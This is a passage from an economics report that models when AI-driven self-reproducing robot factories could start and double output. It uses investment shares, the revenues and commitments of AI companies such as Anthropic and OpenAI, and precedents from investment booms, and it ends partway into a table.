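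Cutting the investment share from 13% to 1% therefore makes the wait for the start date eight times as long and the wait for the doubling date about twice as long. But the doubling date slips by more than four years, compared with a year and a half for the start date. So how much funding matters depends on which date is meant and whether the delay is measured in years or in proportion to the original wait.

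In the 1% row, halving g from 0.6 to 0.3 moves the doubling date by more than six years, which is more than a tenfold cut in funding would move it. The same change moves the start date by five months. Research effort should therefore mostly go into estimating θ if the goal is to predict when the industrial explosion begins, and into estimating g if the goal is to predict when output doubles.

Outside money quickly becomes less important. The sector's own additions overtake the investors' when gK equals θY, which happens after ln(2)/g years, or 14 months when g is 0.6. This time doesn't depend on θ, because investors who put in more build a larger sector but also keep adding more to it. If investors who had been putting in 1% of GDP stopped permanently after three years, the doubling date would slip by less than four months, compared with 14 months if they stopped after 14 months. A short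 boom can therefore have most of the effect of sustained investment, provided that the factories it paid for can reproduce themselves.

### Initial growth, and working backwards from a date

In the model, the new factories initially add about θ/κ to the annual economic growth rate, because investors buy capital worth θ of GDP each year and each dollar of capital produces 1/κ dollars of output a year. That is 4.3 percentage points at an investment share of 13%, 1.7 points at 5%, and 0.3 points at 1%.

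An extra third of a percentage point of growth is easy to miss in the national accounts. If 1% of GDP were invested, the first stage of an industrial explosion could therefore look like an ordinary good year. The lack of a jump in growth in the first year would not alone show that the explosion hadn't begun.

Another reason the 4.3 points at the top of the range are too generous is that the rule, like the model, holds the rest of the economy constant. An investment share of 13% would take all of today's physical investment, and Binder notes that most reinvestment today goes to replacing worn-out capital. If only half of the 13% is replacement and investors divert all of it, the old economy's capital would shrink by about 2% a year, which would cancel half of the gain. The 13% row is best treated as the limit of what the model can describe.

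The rule is wrong in the other direction when g is high. At g = 0.6, a dollar of autonomous capital produces 60 cents of new capital every year, so it takes only $1.67 of capital to produce a dollar of output, not $3. Binder's higher ratio reflects the present mix of goods, including housing services, which need a great deal of capital, so it is the right one for estimating when robots could reproduce today's economy as it is. If we instead want to know when the value of their output equals today's GDP, whatever they are making, the doubling dates in the g = 0.6 column are about a year too late, and initial growth is nearly twice θ/κ. At g = 0.3 the two methods give almost the same results.

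A reader can also run the formula backwards to find the investment share hidden in somebody else's date:

θ = κg / (e^(gt) − 1)

With g = 0.6, doubling output five years after full automation takes investment of 9.4% of GDP a year, which is very high but below Binder's ceiling. Doubling it in three years would take 36%, which is implausibly high, so a forecaster who expects this must be assuming a much faster self-reproduction rate and should explain where that rate comes from. Replacing κ with 0.01κ gives the investment needed for a given start date. Starting within one year takes 2.2% of GDP, or about $720 billion, and starting within two years takes 0.8%, or about $260 billion.

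### How far to trust the model

The formula assumes that factory prices stay constant, which is reasonable when θ is small but a poor assumption near the ceiling. If competition for machinery and construction raised their prices by half, the start date at an investment share of 1% would move from 1.7 years to 2.2, and the doubling date from 8.7 to 9.3. Those changes are small, but prices may rise far more than that if someone tries to spend $4 trillion a year.

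The model also leaves out the time it takes to build the first factories. Binder's 0.59 allows for delays once the sector is growing, but the start dates in the table treat capital as ready as soon as investors pay for it. Nobody could turn $990 billion into working factories in eleven weeks. For shares of 5% and above, the start date depends mostly on how quickly the first factories can be built, and the figures in the table are only a lower limit.

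The assumption of full automation from the first day is harder to defend. The calculation of g requires a complete set of industries in the right proportions, from mines to chip plants, but a new autonomous sector could not buy a small fraction of a steel mill. It would have to trade with ordinary firms for whatever it could not yet make. This is no obstacle while the sector is small compared with the rest of the economy, and Binder's model already has goods coming in from outside. But the sector's growth would depend for some years on human workers in other companies.

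It may also be impossible to automate some tasks. Binder answers that workers displaced from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. This works if the displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to move. Even if only a quarter of them moved, production could grow fivefold, and the doubling date would arrive before the shortage. The argument is weaker if the remaining tasks need a rare skill, because most of the displaced workers couldn't do them.

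Full reinvestment is the easiest assumption to relax, because consumption lowers g. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which is a g of about 0.4. He thinks owners would reinvest more than half because they are competing with each other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equal countries that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. This is a good reason for rival states to reinvest, and perhaps for rival companies. It applies less to a single dominant owner, who could slow down without being overtaken.

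It is not obvious why anyone would pay for factories whose only product is more factories, since companies today build factories to supply things people want, such as cars and kitchens. One answer is that people want far more goods than they have. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Another answer is that states in an arms race can use any number of weapons, and the factories to make them.

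The first answer works for less time than it seems to, because at g = 0.6 a sector that already matched world output would need less than four years to grow tenfold. Prices would also fall as the sector grew, reducing the profits that persuade owners to reinvest. The self-reproduction rate measures how fast machines can physically reproduce themselves, and a sector short of customers might grow far more slowly. But the objection matters little for a start date, because the sector's output is then worth about 1% of GDP. Finding buyers for an extra $330 billion of goods a year is not hard, particularly when robots are cheaper than the workers they replace.

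Vasco Grilo raised a more general objection in September 2026 when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Grilo gives no further argument there, but the point is correct about the formula, which takes θ as given. If people decide to invest nothing, the start date never comes.

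Binder replies that somebody will decide to invest. If one American state bans the robots, he argues, the factories will move to a neighboring state. If the United States holds back and China does not, China will soon have the larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to hold back, they would still have to police every other country. He concedes that regulation would slow things down.

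The formula partly supports this reply, because starting an autonomous sector takes so little money. A country with a GDP of $330 billion, a hundredth of America's, could invest 10% of it, which is 0.1% of American GDP. With g = 0.6 and no interference, its autonomous sector could match its own economy in just under five years and the American economy in twelve and a half. Larger countries would have time to notice and respond, for example by refusing to sell it chips or machine tools. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect θ to be above zero somewhere, but it doesn't determine whether θ will be 0.1% or 5%. At g = 0.6, that range alone moves the start date by more than four years.

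## Estimating how much AI revenue could pay for robots

The most obvious candidates to pay for robots are the companies that sell AI. A company whose software does an office's work might collect a large part of what the office used to pay its staff, and could spend whatever is left after its own bills on robot factories. In late 2026, the two best-known AI developers had little or nothing left after theirs.

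### From wages to robot purchases

A forecaster can estimate the sum in five steps.

1. Take the yearly wages for work that AI is able to do.
2. Multiply by the share of that work that employers actually hand over to AI.
3. Multiply by the price of the AI as a fraction of the wages it replaces. This gives the sellers' revenue.
4. Subtract running costs, such as staff, electricity and the computing that serves customers.
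5. Subtract what the sellers spend on more computing, to train better models and serve more customers.

Whatever remains could buy robots and the factories that make them.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's total pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI can do $20 trillion of that work and employers hand over a quarter of it, or $5 trillion. If AI companies charge a tenth of the wages they replace, they take in $500 billion. A cash margin of 30% (the part of revenue left after running costs) leaves them $150 billion. If they put half of that into computing, they have $75 billion for robots, or a little under 0.25% of US GDP.

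With a self-reproduction rate of 0.6, the seeding formula converts this to a start date of 3.6 years and a doubling date of about 11 years. So AI revenue alone could start an industrial explosion, but slowly.

The second step is easy to skip. The growth model that Potlogea and Ho describe counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whether or not anybody uses AI for it. Multiplying wages by a figure that counts tasks this way would overstate revenue, perhaps by a lot in the first years. The example also compares revenue from employers worldwide with US GDP, which assumes that the sellers build their robot factories in the United States.

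### Why the price matters most

Doubling the amount of work that employers hand over to AI doubles the money for robots, if running costs double too. The price that AI companies charge has a much larger effect, because doing the work costs them the same amount ($350 billion in the example) whatever they charge. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Left for robots | Share of US GDP | Start date in years (g = 0.6) |
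|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 billion | 0.23% | 3.6 |
| Computing takes a quarter of the cash, not half | $113 billion | 0.34% | 3.1 |
| Employers hand over twice as much work | $150 billion | 0.45% | 2.7 |
| Running costs fall by half | $163 billion | 0.49% | 2.6 |
| AI costs 20% of the wage, not 10% | $325 billion | 0.98% | 1.7 |
| AI costs 7% of the wage, not 10% | Nothing | 0% | Never, without other money |

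Doubling the price of AI work more than quadruples the money for robots, and cutting it by 30% leaves no money for them. At 8% of the wage, sellers keep one cent instead of three for each dollar of wages they replace, so they would have to sell three times as much work to earn the same cash.

The price is also the hardest of these numbers to guess. Binder's figure of $425,000 for a server that can do the mental work of about 130 people gives a rough idea of the range. If each of them earned $50,000, the server would replace $6.5 million of wages a year, and its owner could charge nearly that much if there were no competitors. But if the server lasts four years, it costs only about $106,000 a year before electricity, or 1.6% of the wages. Strong competition could push the price most of the way down to that.

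### What Anthropic and OpenAI had left in late 2026

The accounts Anthropic had to publish before it could sell shares to the public are better evidence than any forecast of how much money an AI developer has left after expenses. The company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. But it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its amended prospectus of 2 November, attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. The short-term contracts cost significantly more than long-term ones.

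The donation charges took no cash out of the business, so the loss makes Anthropic look poorer than it was. Without them and without pay in shares, the company had an operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. That is about $2.5 billion for the quarter, and half the margin in the example. (Anthropic's much larger net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, and is no guide to its ability to buy robots.)

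Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year gives a similar answer. Operations brought in $3.93 billion and capital expenditure took $482 million, which left about $3.45 billion (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). A full year at that rate would yield roughly $7 billion, or 0.02% of US GDP. If Anthropic spent that much on robot factories every year and nobody else spent anything, the start date would be more than seven years away.

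Anthropic's capital expenditure was so small because it rents most of its computing. Its running costs therefore already include much of the spending that belongs in the fifth step, so a forecaster who took its 15% margin and then set aside half of it for computing would subtract some of that spending twice. This problem will shrink as Anthropic starts to buy its own chips for some data centres, which Tully describes as a new and much more capital-intensive approach.

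OpenAI is further from having money to spare. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI told investors its operating loss had grown to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion the quarter before. Its costs were therefore more than twice its revenue. The full loss was larger, because this figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*. An operating loss also differs from cash spent, so OpenAI's bank balance did not necessarily fall by $10.9 billion.

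The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies charge customers for its models, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). In October OpenAI reported yearly revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that the higher figure had included partners' sales in full. Money that a partner keeps cannot pay for the developer's robots, so the lower figure is the right one for this calculation.

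Together, the two developers had revenue of about $27 billion in the quarter, a yearly rate of $108 billion, and lost more than $8 billion by their own adjusted figures. Their combined revenue had grown by 48% in three months. Four more quarters of growth at that rate would bring it to the $500 billion a year in the example, but this extrapolation could easily be wrong, because Anthropic's growth had just slowed from 144% a quarter to 47%.

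### Why so much revenue leaves so little cash

A developer whose sales rise by half in three months has to pay for much of its computing before the customers arrive. It also has to train its next model while the current one brings in revenue. Anthropic's finances improved quickly when its sales outpaced its computing bill. By Tully's figures, it earned about 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it took on the expensive short-term contracts and made another operating loss.

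Anthropic has already promised a great deal of its future revenue to suppliers. Its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure, according to the prospectus quoted by Rijo. The contracts run for about two decades, but $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

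Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in its main computing contracts. But its customers are free to leave, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, writes that slower demand could hurt its margins. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to recoup its spending on computing.

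Revenue can therefore grow several times over without leaving any money for robots. A forecaster who expects $500 billion of AI revenue should first find out how much of it the sellers have already promised to data-centre owners.

AI developers lose money partly because they choose to keep training new models. A developer that stopped could keep more of its revenue for a while, until rivals with better models took its customers. If the leading companies all slowed down together, they might quickly have spare cash. If demand stalled instead, which Williams thinks possible, they would still have to pay for their contracts but have less money to do so.

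Anthropic has plenty of money, though. It had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its first public sale of shares and another $26.0 billion from a private sale, both before fees. Together, the sales raised 34 times the free cash the business had generated in the first half of the year. Anthropic could spend some of this on robots, but a forecaster should count that money as investment, not AI revenue.

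### The companies that sell the computing

The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. All of them make or design chips or rent out computing, and together they could invest $26 billion in a single customer. Much of what AI developers spend is income for companies like these. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud alone.

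"AI revenue" can therefore mean two very different sums, and a forecast that counts only the developers' money will miss what cloud and chip companies keep. In the illustrative example, suppose these companies receive $250 billion of the $350 billion in running costs and keep 30% of it as cash. They would then have $75 billion before any investment of their own, as much as the developers had left for robots.

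However, most of the large cloud companies already spend their cash on building data centres, so spending on robots would have to compete with spending on computing for these companies' profits too. Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips and needs fewer buildings of its own, so it is freer to invest elsewhere.

Adding the suppliers' revenue to the developers' revenue would count the developers' payments to suppliers twice, so a forecaster should add up only what each company has left after paying the others.

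### How much of the value AI sellers could keep

The price step depends on competition, and Potlogea and Ho make good arguments on both sides in the same article. They write that if AI automated everything, it would capture much of the $50 trillion that workers now earn. But they also suggest that individual AI companies may capture only a small fraction of the benefits, as one possible explanation for why investors spend so much less on AI than is optimal in their model.

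Recent price trends favour customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Free alternatives also arrive quickly. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has little power to keep the price up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If the same lag held after AGI, the first company to sell a complete artificial office worker would have about three months before its customers could run something similar themselves, paying for the computing but not for the model.

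The three-month figure comes from benchmark scores, and a model can match another's scores and still be worse at long or unusual jobs. The developers of open models could also stop giving them away once they became valuable enough.

AI companies are already competing on price. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, helped by "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

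But $600 million is only about 5% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. A 13-fold yearly fall in price means a fall of nearly half every quarter, so if customers had simply bought the same ability at the new market price, Anthropic's revenue would have dropped by more than $5 billion. Most of them seem to have wanted the better model. The comparison is rough, because a better model at an unchanged price also gives customers more for their money, but Anthropic would not record it as a price cut. Still, it suggests that a seller can keep its prices up as long as it offers something better than last year's model.

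This defence may weaken after AGI. Customers will pay extra for a model that writes better software, but once a model can do a clerk's job perfectly well, a more capable one adds little. Sellers might then keep high prices for research, design and management, where ability still makes a difference, but not for routine work.

A shortage of computing power could also keep prices high. If AI could do far more valuable work than the world's chips could handle, employers would bid against each other for computing time. Open-weight models would not help them, because those need chips too. In Binder's example, a server's owner could then charge much closer to $6.5 million a year than to $106,000.

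An AI developer benefits from a shortage of this kind only if it owns its computing or has fixed the price in advance. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid extra for short-term computing and its margin fell. The extra money went to the companies that rented it the chips. Anthropic expects its own dedicated data centres to replace the short-term contracts with cheaper capacity.

Even the owners who profit most from AI might not buy many robots. A $425,000 server that earned $6.5 million a year would pay for itself in under a month, whereas a robot takes about a year on Forethought's estimate. While computing is that scarce, owners who want the highest return will buy more computing. Robots will look like the better investment once computing is plentiful, but by then much of the money will have gone to customers through lower prices. Any estimate that assumes both a very high price for AI and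 a small share of revenue spent on computing is therefore suspect.

### What customers could do with their savings

In the example, employers pay $500 billion for work that used to cost them $5 trillion. They save $4.5 trillion, nine times the AI companies' revenue. If they put 5% of those savings into robots, they would spend $225 billion, three times as much as the AI companies would.

If a price war cuts the price of AI from 10% of the wage to 7%, the AI companies' $75 billion in robot spending disappears, but employers save another $150 billion and spend 5% of it on robots. Total spending on robots falls by less than a quarter, from $300 billion to about $233 billion.

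The 5% is a guess, and employers might invest much less. Employers with many competitors would have to pass most of their savings on to customers. The savings are also lost wages, and people who lose their jobs buy less, which gives businesses less reason to expand. Manufacturers and warehouse owners seem most likely to invest, because they would still be paying people to do physical work after automating their offices. If employers pay their savings out to shareholders, who then buy shares in a robot maker, a forecaster should count that money only under capital markets.

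### What AI companies spend on robots now

Anthropic's accounts show that it spends at most a small amount on robots. Its $482 million of capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 covered all long-lived equipment. Even if all of that had gone to robots, it would be about $1 billion a year, or 0.003% of US GDP. Anthropic's commitments are almost entirely for computing, and if as much as 1% of them were for something else, that would be $9 billion over many years.

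Capital expenditure excludes researchers' salaries and shares in other companies, so Anthropic could support robotics in ways that these figures miss. But its stated priorities lie elsewhere. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. That plan requires more computing but few robots.

Some other companies work on both AI and robots. Google DeepMind develops models that control robots, and Tesla is developing a humanoid robot and the AI to run it. This research could determine whether robots become useful, but a research programme costs far less than a chain of factories, so it is weak evidence about the share of AI revenue that could be invested in robots.

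The lack of spending today is weak evidence too, since companies have no reason to build factories for robots that cannot yet do the work. The contracts are more informative because they will outlast the present generation of AI. If AGI arrived within a few years, Anthropic would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and would have to pay that before spending its new revenue on robots.

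## Estimating what investors and lenders would supply

AI companies could build robot factories long before they had spare cash if investors believed in the future profits. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and should earn $400 million a year for ten years, starting in the third year. Investors who want a return of 15% a year would pay about $1.5 billion today for those earnings. The founders could sell two thirds of the business to pay for the factory and keep the other third. But if investors expected a third less profit, the business would be worth only about what the factory costs, and the founders would have to sell nearly all of it. If investors expected even less, they wouldn't fund the factory.

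### What limits each source of money

A company can most easily spend the profit from its existing business, since it doesn't have to persuade outside investors or lenders. But this funding is limited by what the business earns, and the largest technology companies have now reached that limit. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time.

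A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing owners give up part of the future profits. *Financing the AI boom* warned in January 2026 that share sales might be slow and expensive, because AI share prices are volatile and companies can sell new shares only in short favourable periods. Anthropic's public share sale ten months later showed how favourable those periods can be, but they can also end abruptly. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day in late October after its results disappointed investors. The fall erased $500 billion of market value, nearly ten times what Alphabet had invested in the quarter.

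Bondholders receive fixed payments, so they care more about whether the borrower might fail than about how large its profits could be. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* reports that the cost of insuring the large cloud companies' debt against default rose as they borrowed more, especially for those with lower credit ratings.

Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks. The funds negotiate each loan separately and usually hold it until the borrower repays, which suits large and unusual projects. According to *Financing the AI boom*, they had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, nearly 8% of all private credit, and the total might reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Morgan Stanley has projected about $800 billion of private credit for data centres over 2025–28. The 2030 estimate is for loans outstanding and Morgan Stanley's is for new lending,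 but the two are still hard to reconcile. Private credit funds manage only about $2.2 trillion in total, so they would need to raise a lot of new money to lend as much as Morgan Stanley projects.

Suppliers can also lend customers the money to buy equipment, or buy shares in those customers, as Nvidia does. This works only while the supplier is rich, and if demand falls, the supplier loses both its sales and its investment. Lenders may accept the equipment as security. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes loans secured by AI chips.

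Many recent deals combine several of these methods. Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, a data-centre project costing around $30 billion, to outside investors and will rent the building from them. Lenders accept such arrangements because they trust Meta to pay the rent. A robot start-up could not offer that assurance itself, but a carmaker or a large retailer could provide something similar by agreeing to buy its robots for ten years. Lenders would still worry about the factory's resale value, because a plant built to make the first models might be worth very little if robot prices fell tenfold, as Todd expects once production has grown a thousandfold. So the earliest robot factories will probably depend on shareholders and retained profits, with most of the debt coming later.

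### The AI boom as a precedent

The AI boom is the best-measured example of investors paying for machines well before the revenue arrives. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the capital expenditure of the five companies from their accounts and forecasts.

| Year | Capex of the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
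| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages are approximate because they compare worldwide spending with American GDP. None of the companies had given a formal forecast for 2027. Spending was flat in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and then rose by 51%, 69% and 98% in successive years.

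The companies' latest spending guidance is slightly above the June forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected from Oracle brings the total for the five to about $795 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, close to the June estimate of $985 billion. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it was short of money.

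The companies are running out of their own cash, however. The four companies' combined free cash flow (operating cash left after capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Growing sales or outside investors will have to fund most of any further increase in spending.

It is hard to tell how much of the boom is already funded by debt, because much of the borrowing is by separate companies that don't appear in the technology companies' accounts. The most useful figure is a Morgan Stanley projection, reported in an earlier draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, that debt will supply about 40% of the $2.9 trillion needed for 2025–28, or a little over $1.1 trillion. *The economics of the AI boom*, a personal research page, describes the share of capex paid from internal cash falling from about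 100% to about 60% in three years. That is consistent with the projection but may not be independent of it.

The 40% is an average of two different kinds of spending. Technology companies buy most of the chips with their own money, while lenders often cover 70% to 80% of the cost of buildings and power supply, which keep their value longer than chips do. If lenders treated robot factories the same way, they would finance the buildings and the electricity connection, and shareholders would have to pay for most of the robots.

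### What the spending has done to US output

The boom has so far raised American GDP only slightly. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, investment was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The main reason is again imports, which national accountants subtract from GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra investment is spent on imports, and that the share is close to 90% for computers.

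The rise in share prices during the boom has made people more willing to spend, and including it brings the total effect to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this result comes from a single model. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points to the first quarter's annualised growth of 2.1%. Their figure covers only one quarter and includes software, but they too found a large drag from imports, with net imports of computers and parts alone taking 0.45 points off growth.

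An imported machine adds to the autonomous sector's capital just as a domestic one does, so it counts in full towards the start date. But a forecaster who used US GDP to detect the start of an industrial explosion could miss hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

There is little sign that enthusiasm for AI has spread to factories. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and that spending on factory construction fell by 22% in the past year after adjusting for costs. The AI boom may not have caused these declines, though Furman notes that extra demand raises interest rates, which discourages other investment, particularly in housing.

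### Inferring what investors believe

Wachter and Wachter use the capex figures to work out how much more productive companies must think AI has become. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where K is capital and z is productivity. A company keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the return its investors require and the wear on the equipment. For AI they set these at 15% and 25% a year, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents. More capital lowers the earnings of the last dollar, and higher productivity raises them. If productivity rises by some factor B, the last dollar earns 40 cents again only when capital has also risen by the factor B.

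They assume that the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. Since a quarter wears out each year, the companies must have had $620 billion of capital. When the productivity boom arrives, they raise their capital to B times that level in one year, and then spend three years replacing what wears out of the larger stock. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion of capex for 2024–27 gives

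B = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

So companies are investing as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. Using $795 billion instead of $755 billion for 2026 barely changes the result. In this calculation, only about $1.05 trillion of the spending increases the stock of AI capital, and the rest replaces equipment as it wears out.

The model also shows why investors might provide money before a breakthrough. Wachter and Wachter suppose that in 2028 companies see a 50% chance of a second boom of the same size the following year. That possibility alone raises the capital they want from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion. Investors who saw a good chance of capable robots might likewise pay for factories before the robots were ready. But the 50% is an assumption. Wachter and Wachter chose it for each of two years because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and their estimates of AI's effect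 on GDP by 2030, which range from 5% to 58%, depend heavily on it.

Inferring productivity from capex could go wrong in several ways. The calculation measures only what managers believe, and they may be wrong, as telecoms companies were when they laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Companies may also be competing for a market that only a few of them can win, in which case each company's spending makes sense only if its rivals lose. To address this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied boom ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle, so each company still expects at least a doubling. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if most of the companies lose, much of the equipment will have been wasted.

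The implied boom also rises to between 3.4 and 5.0 times if companies do most of their catching up near the end of the period, according to slides by Wachter and Wachter. The implied boom falls if part of the spending is preparation for later breakthroughs. If investors have become willing to accept lower returns, that could explain only a little of the rise, because lowering the required return from 15% to 10% in the same model would increase the desired capital by 22%.

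This method would be hard to use for robots, because it compares investment with a normal level from before the boom, and fully automated factories have no such level.

### Whether a bubble can leave lasting factories

Investors can be wrong about the returns and still pay for useful machines. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, argues that a temporary overvaluation could permanently raise the economy's level of capital.

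In Caballero's model, AI equipment does tasks that workers used to do, so more of the economy's income goes to the people who own capital. They save a larger share as they grow richer, and their extra saving lowers the interest rate, which makes it worthwhile to keep a larger stock of capital. The economy can therefore settle at either of two levels, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. Investors with accurate beliefs would never move it from the lower level to the higher one, because returns in between are too low.

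Overoptimistic investors could push the economy towards a higher level of capital. They bid up the price of capital, companies respond by building more of it, and the investors gradually learn that the returns are disappointing. If investors initially expect an extra return of 6% a year and learn at an initial rate of 0.5 a year, their overestimate falls to 3% after two years and 2% after four. The outcome depends on whether companies can build enough capital before the overestimate becomes too small to support the boom. If they can, share prices fall but the economy continues towards the higher level. Otherwise, share prices crash and the extra capital gradually wears out. In both cases, investors bear the losses and wages never fall below their starting level.

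The argument shows that a bubble could have this effect, but not that the present boom will. Caballero's numerical example is only an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how much capital is enough. The model also assumes that workers own no assets and save nothing. If many workers owned shares through their pensions, less income would shift to people who save more, and the effect would be weaker.

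Railways show what can happen when funding stops midway. Jay Cooke & Company, the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railway across the United States, failed in September 1873, when the track had reached Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota. The railway company did not finish the line until 1883, so a forecast for that line would have been ten years out. Investors did return to railways in general. American railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP from 1865 to 1890, a period that includes the 1873 crash, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's earlier draft.

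The telecoms crash after 2000 came later in the building process. When companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, their shareholders and lenders lost their money, but the cables were already in the ground and new owners could use them. This is roughly what Caballero describes.

The wider economy usually suffers when an investment boom ends. In the earlier booms examined in *Financing the AI boom*, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average, and the largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom. In Furman's model, an end to the AI boom lowers growth by less, about half a point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the next. The BIS bulletin also found little evidence that past booms led to faster growth over the following five years. This is consistent with Caballero, because a permanently larger capital stock raises the level of output but need not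 keep raising its growth rate.

Factories would probably survive a crash better than data centres. At the depreciation rates Wachter and Wachter use, 24% of AI equipment would remain after five years without replacement, compared with 70% of ordinary capital. An automated factory could also keep making machines after its first owner went bankrupt, if its new owners wanted the machines and it could still get materials.

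### A range for robot factories

Investors currently put far less money into robots than into computing. One reported figure for investment in robotics companies in 2025 is $40.7 billion, but it is unconfirmed and may include surgical machines, drones and driverless cars. It would be about a ninth of what the five technology companies invested that year, and 0.12% of US GDP. In one deal in October 2026, the laboratory robot developer Opentrons raised $40 million, an amount that the five companies now spend in less than half an hour.

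Start-ups spend most of the money they raise on engineers and research, not factories. If investors spent the whole $40.7 billion on automated factories every year after AGI, the start date would be 4.6 years away, with a self-reproduction rate of 0.6. If only a quarter of it went into factories, the start date would be nearly seven years away. But today's total, like AI companies' current spending on robots, is only weak evidence about the period after AGI, so it is better treated as a minimum than as a forecast.

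Past investment booms are a better guide to what investors would do once the robots worked. The three cases in the table are this report's judgements. Each is the total that private companies spend on robot factories, whatever mixture of profits, shares and loans they use. The totals already include any revenue that AI companies spend on the factories, so adding that revenue would count it twice. The dates are in years after AGI and use the seeding formula with g = 0.6 and κ = 3.

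| Case | Yearly sum | Share of US GDP | Start date, full funding at once | Start date, three-year build-up | Doubling date, three-year build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
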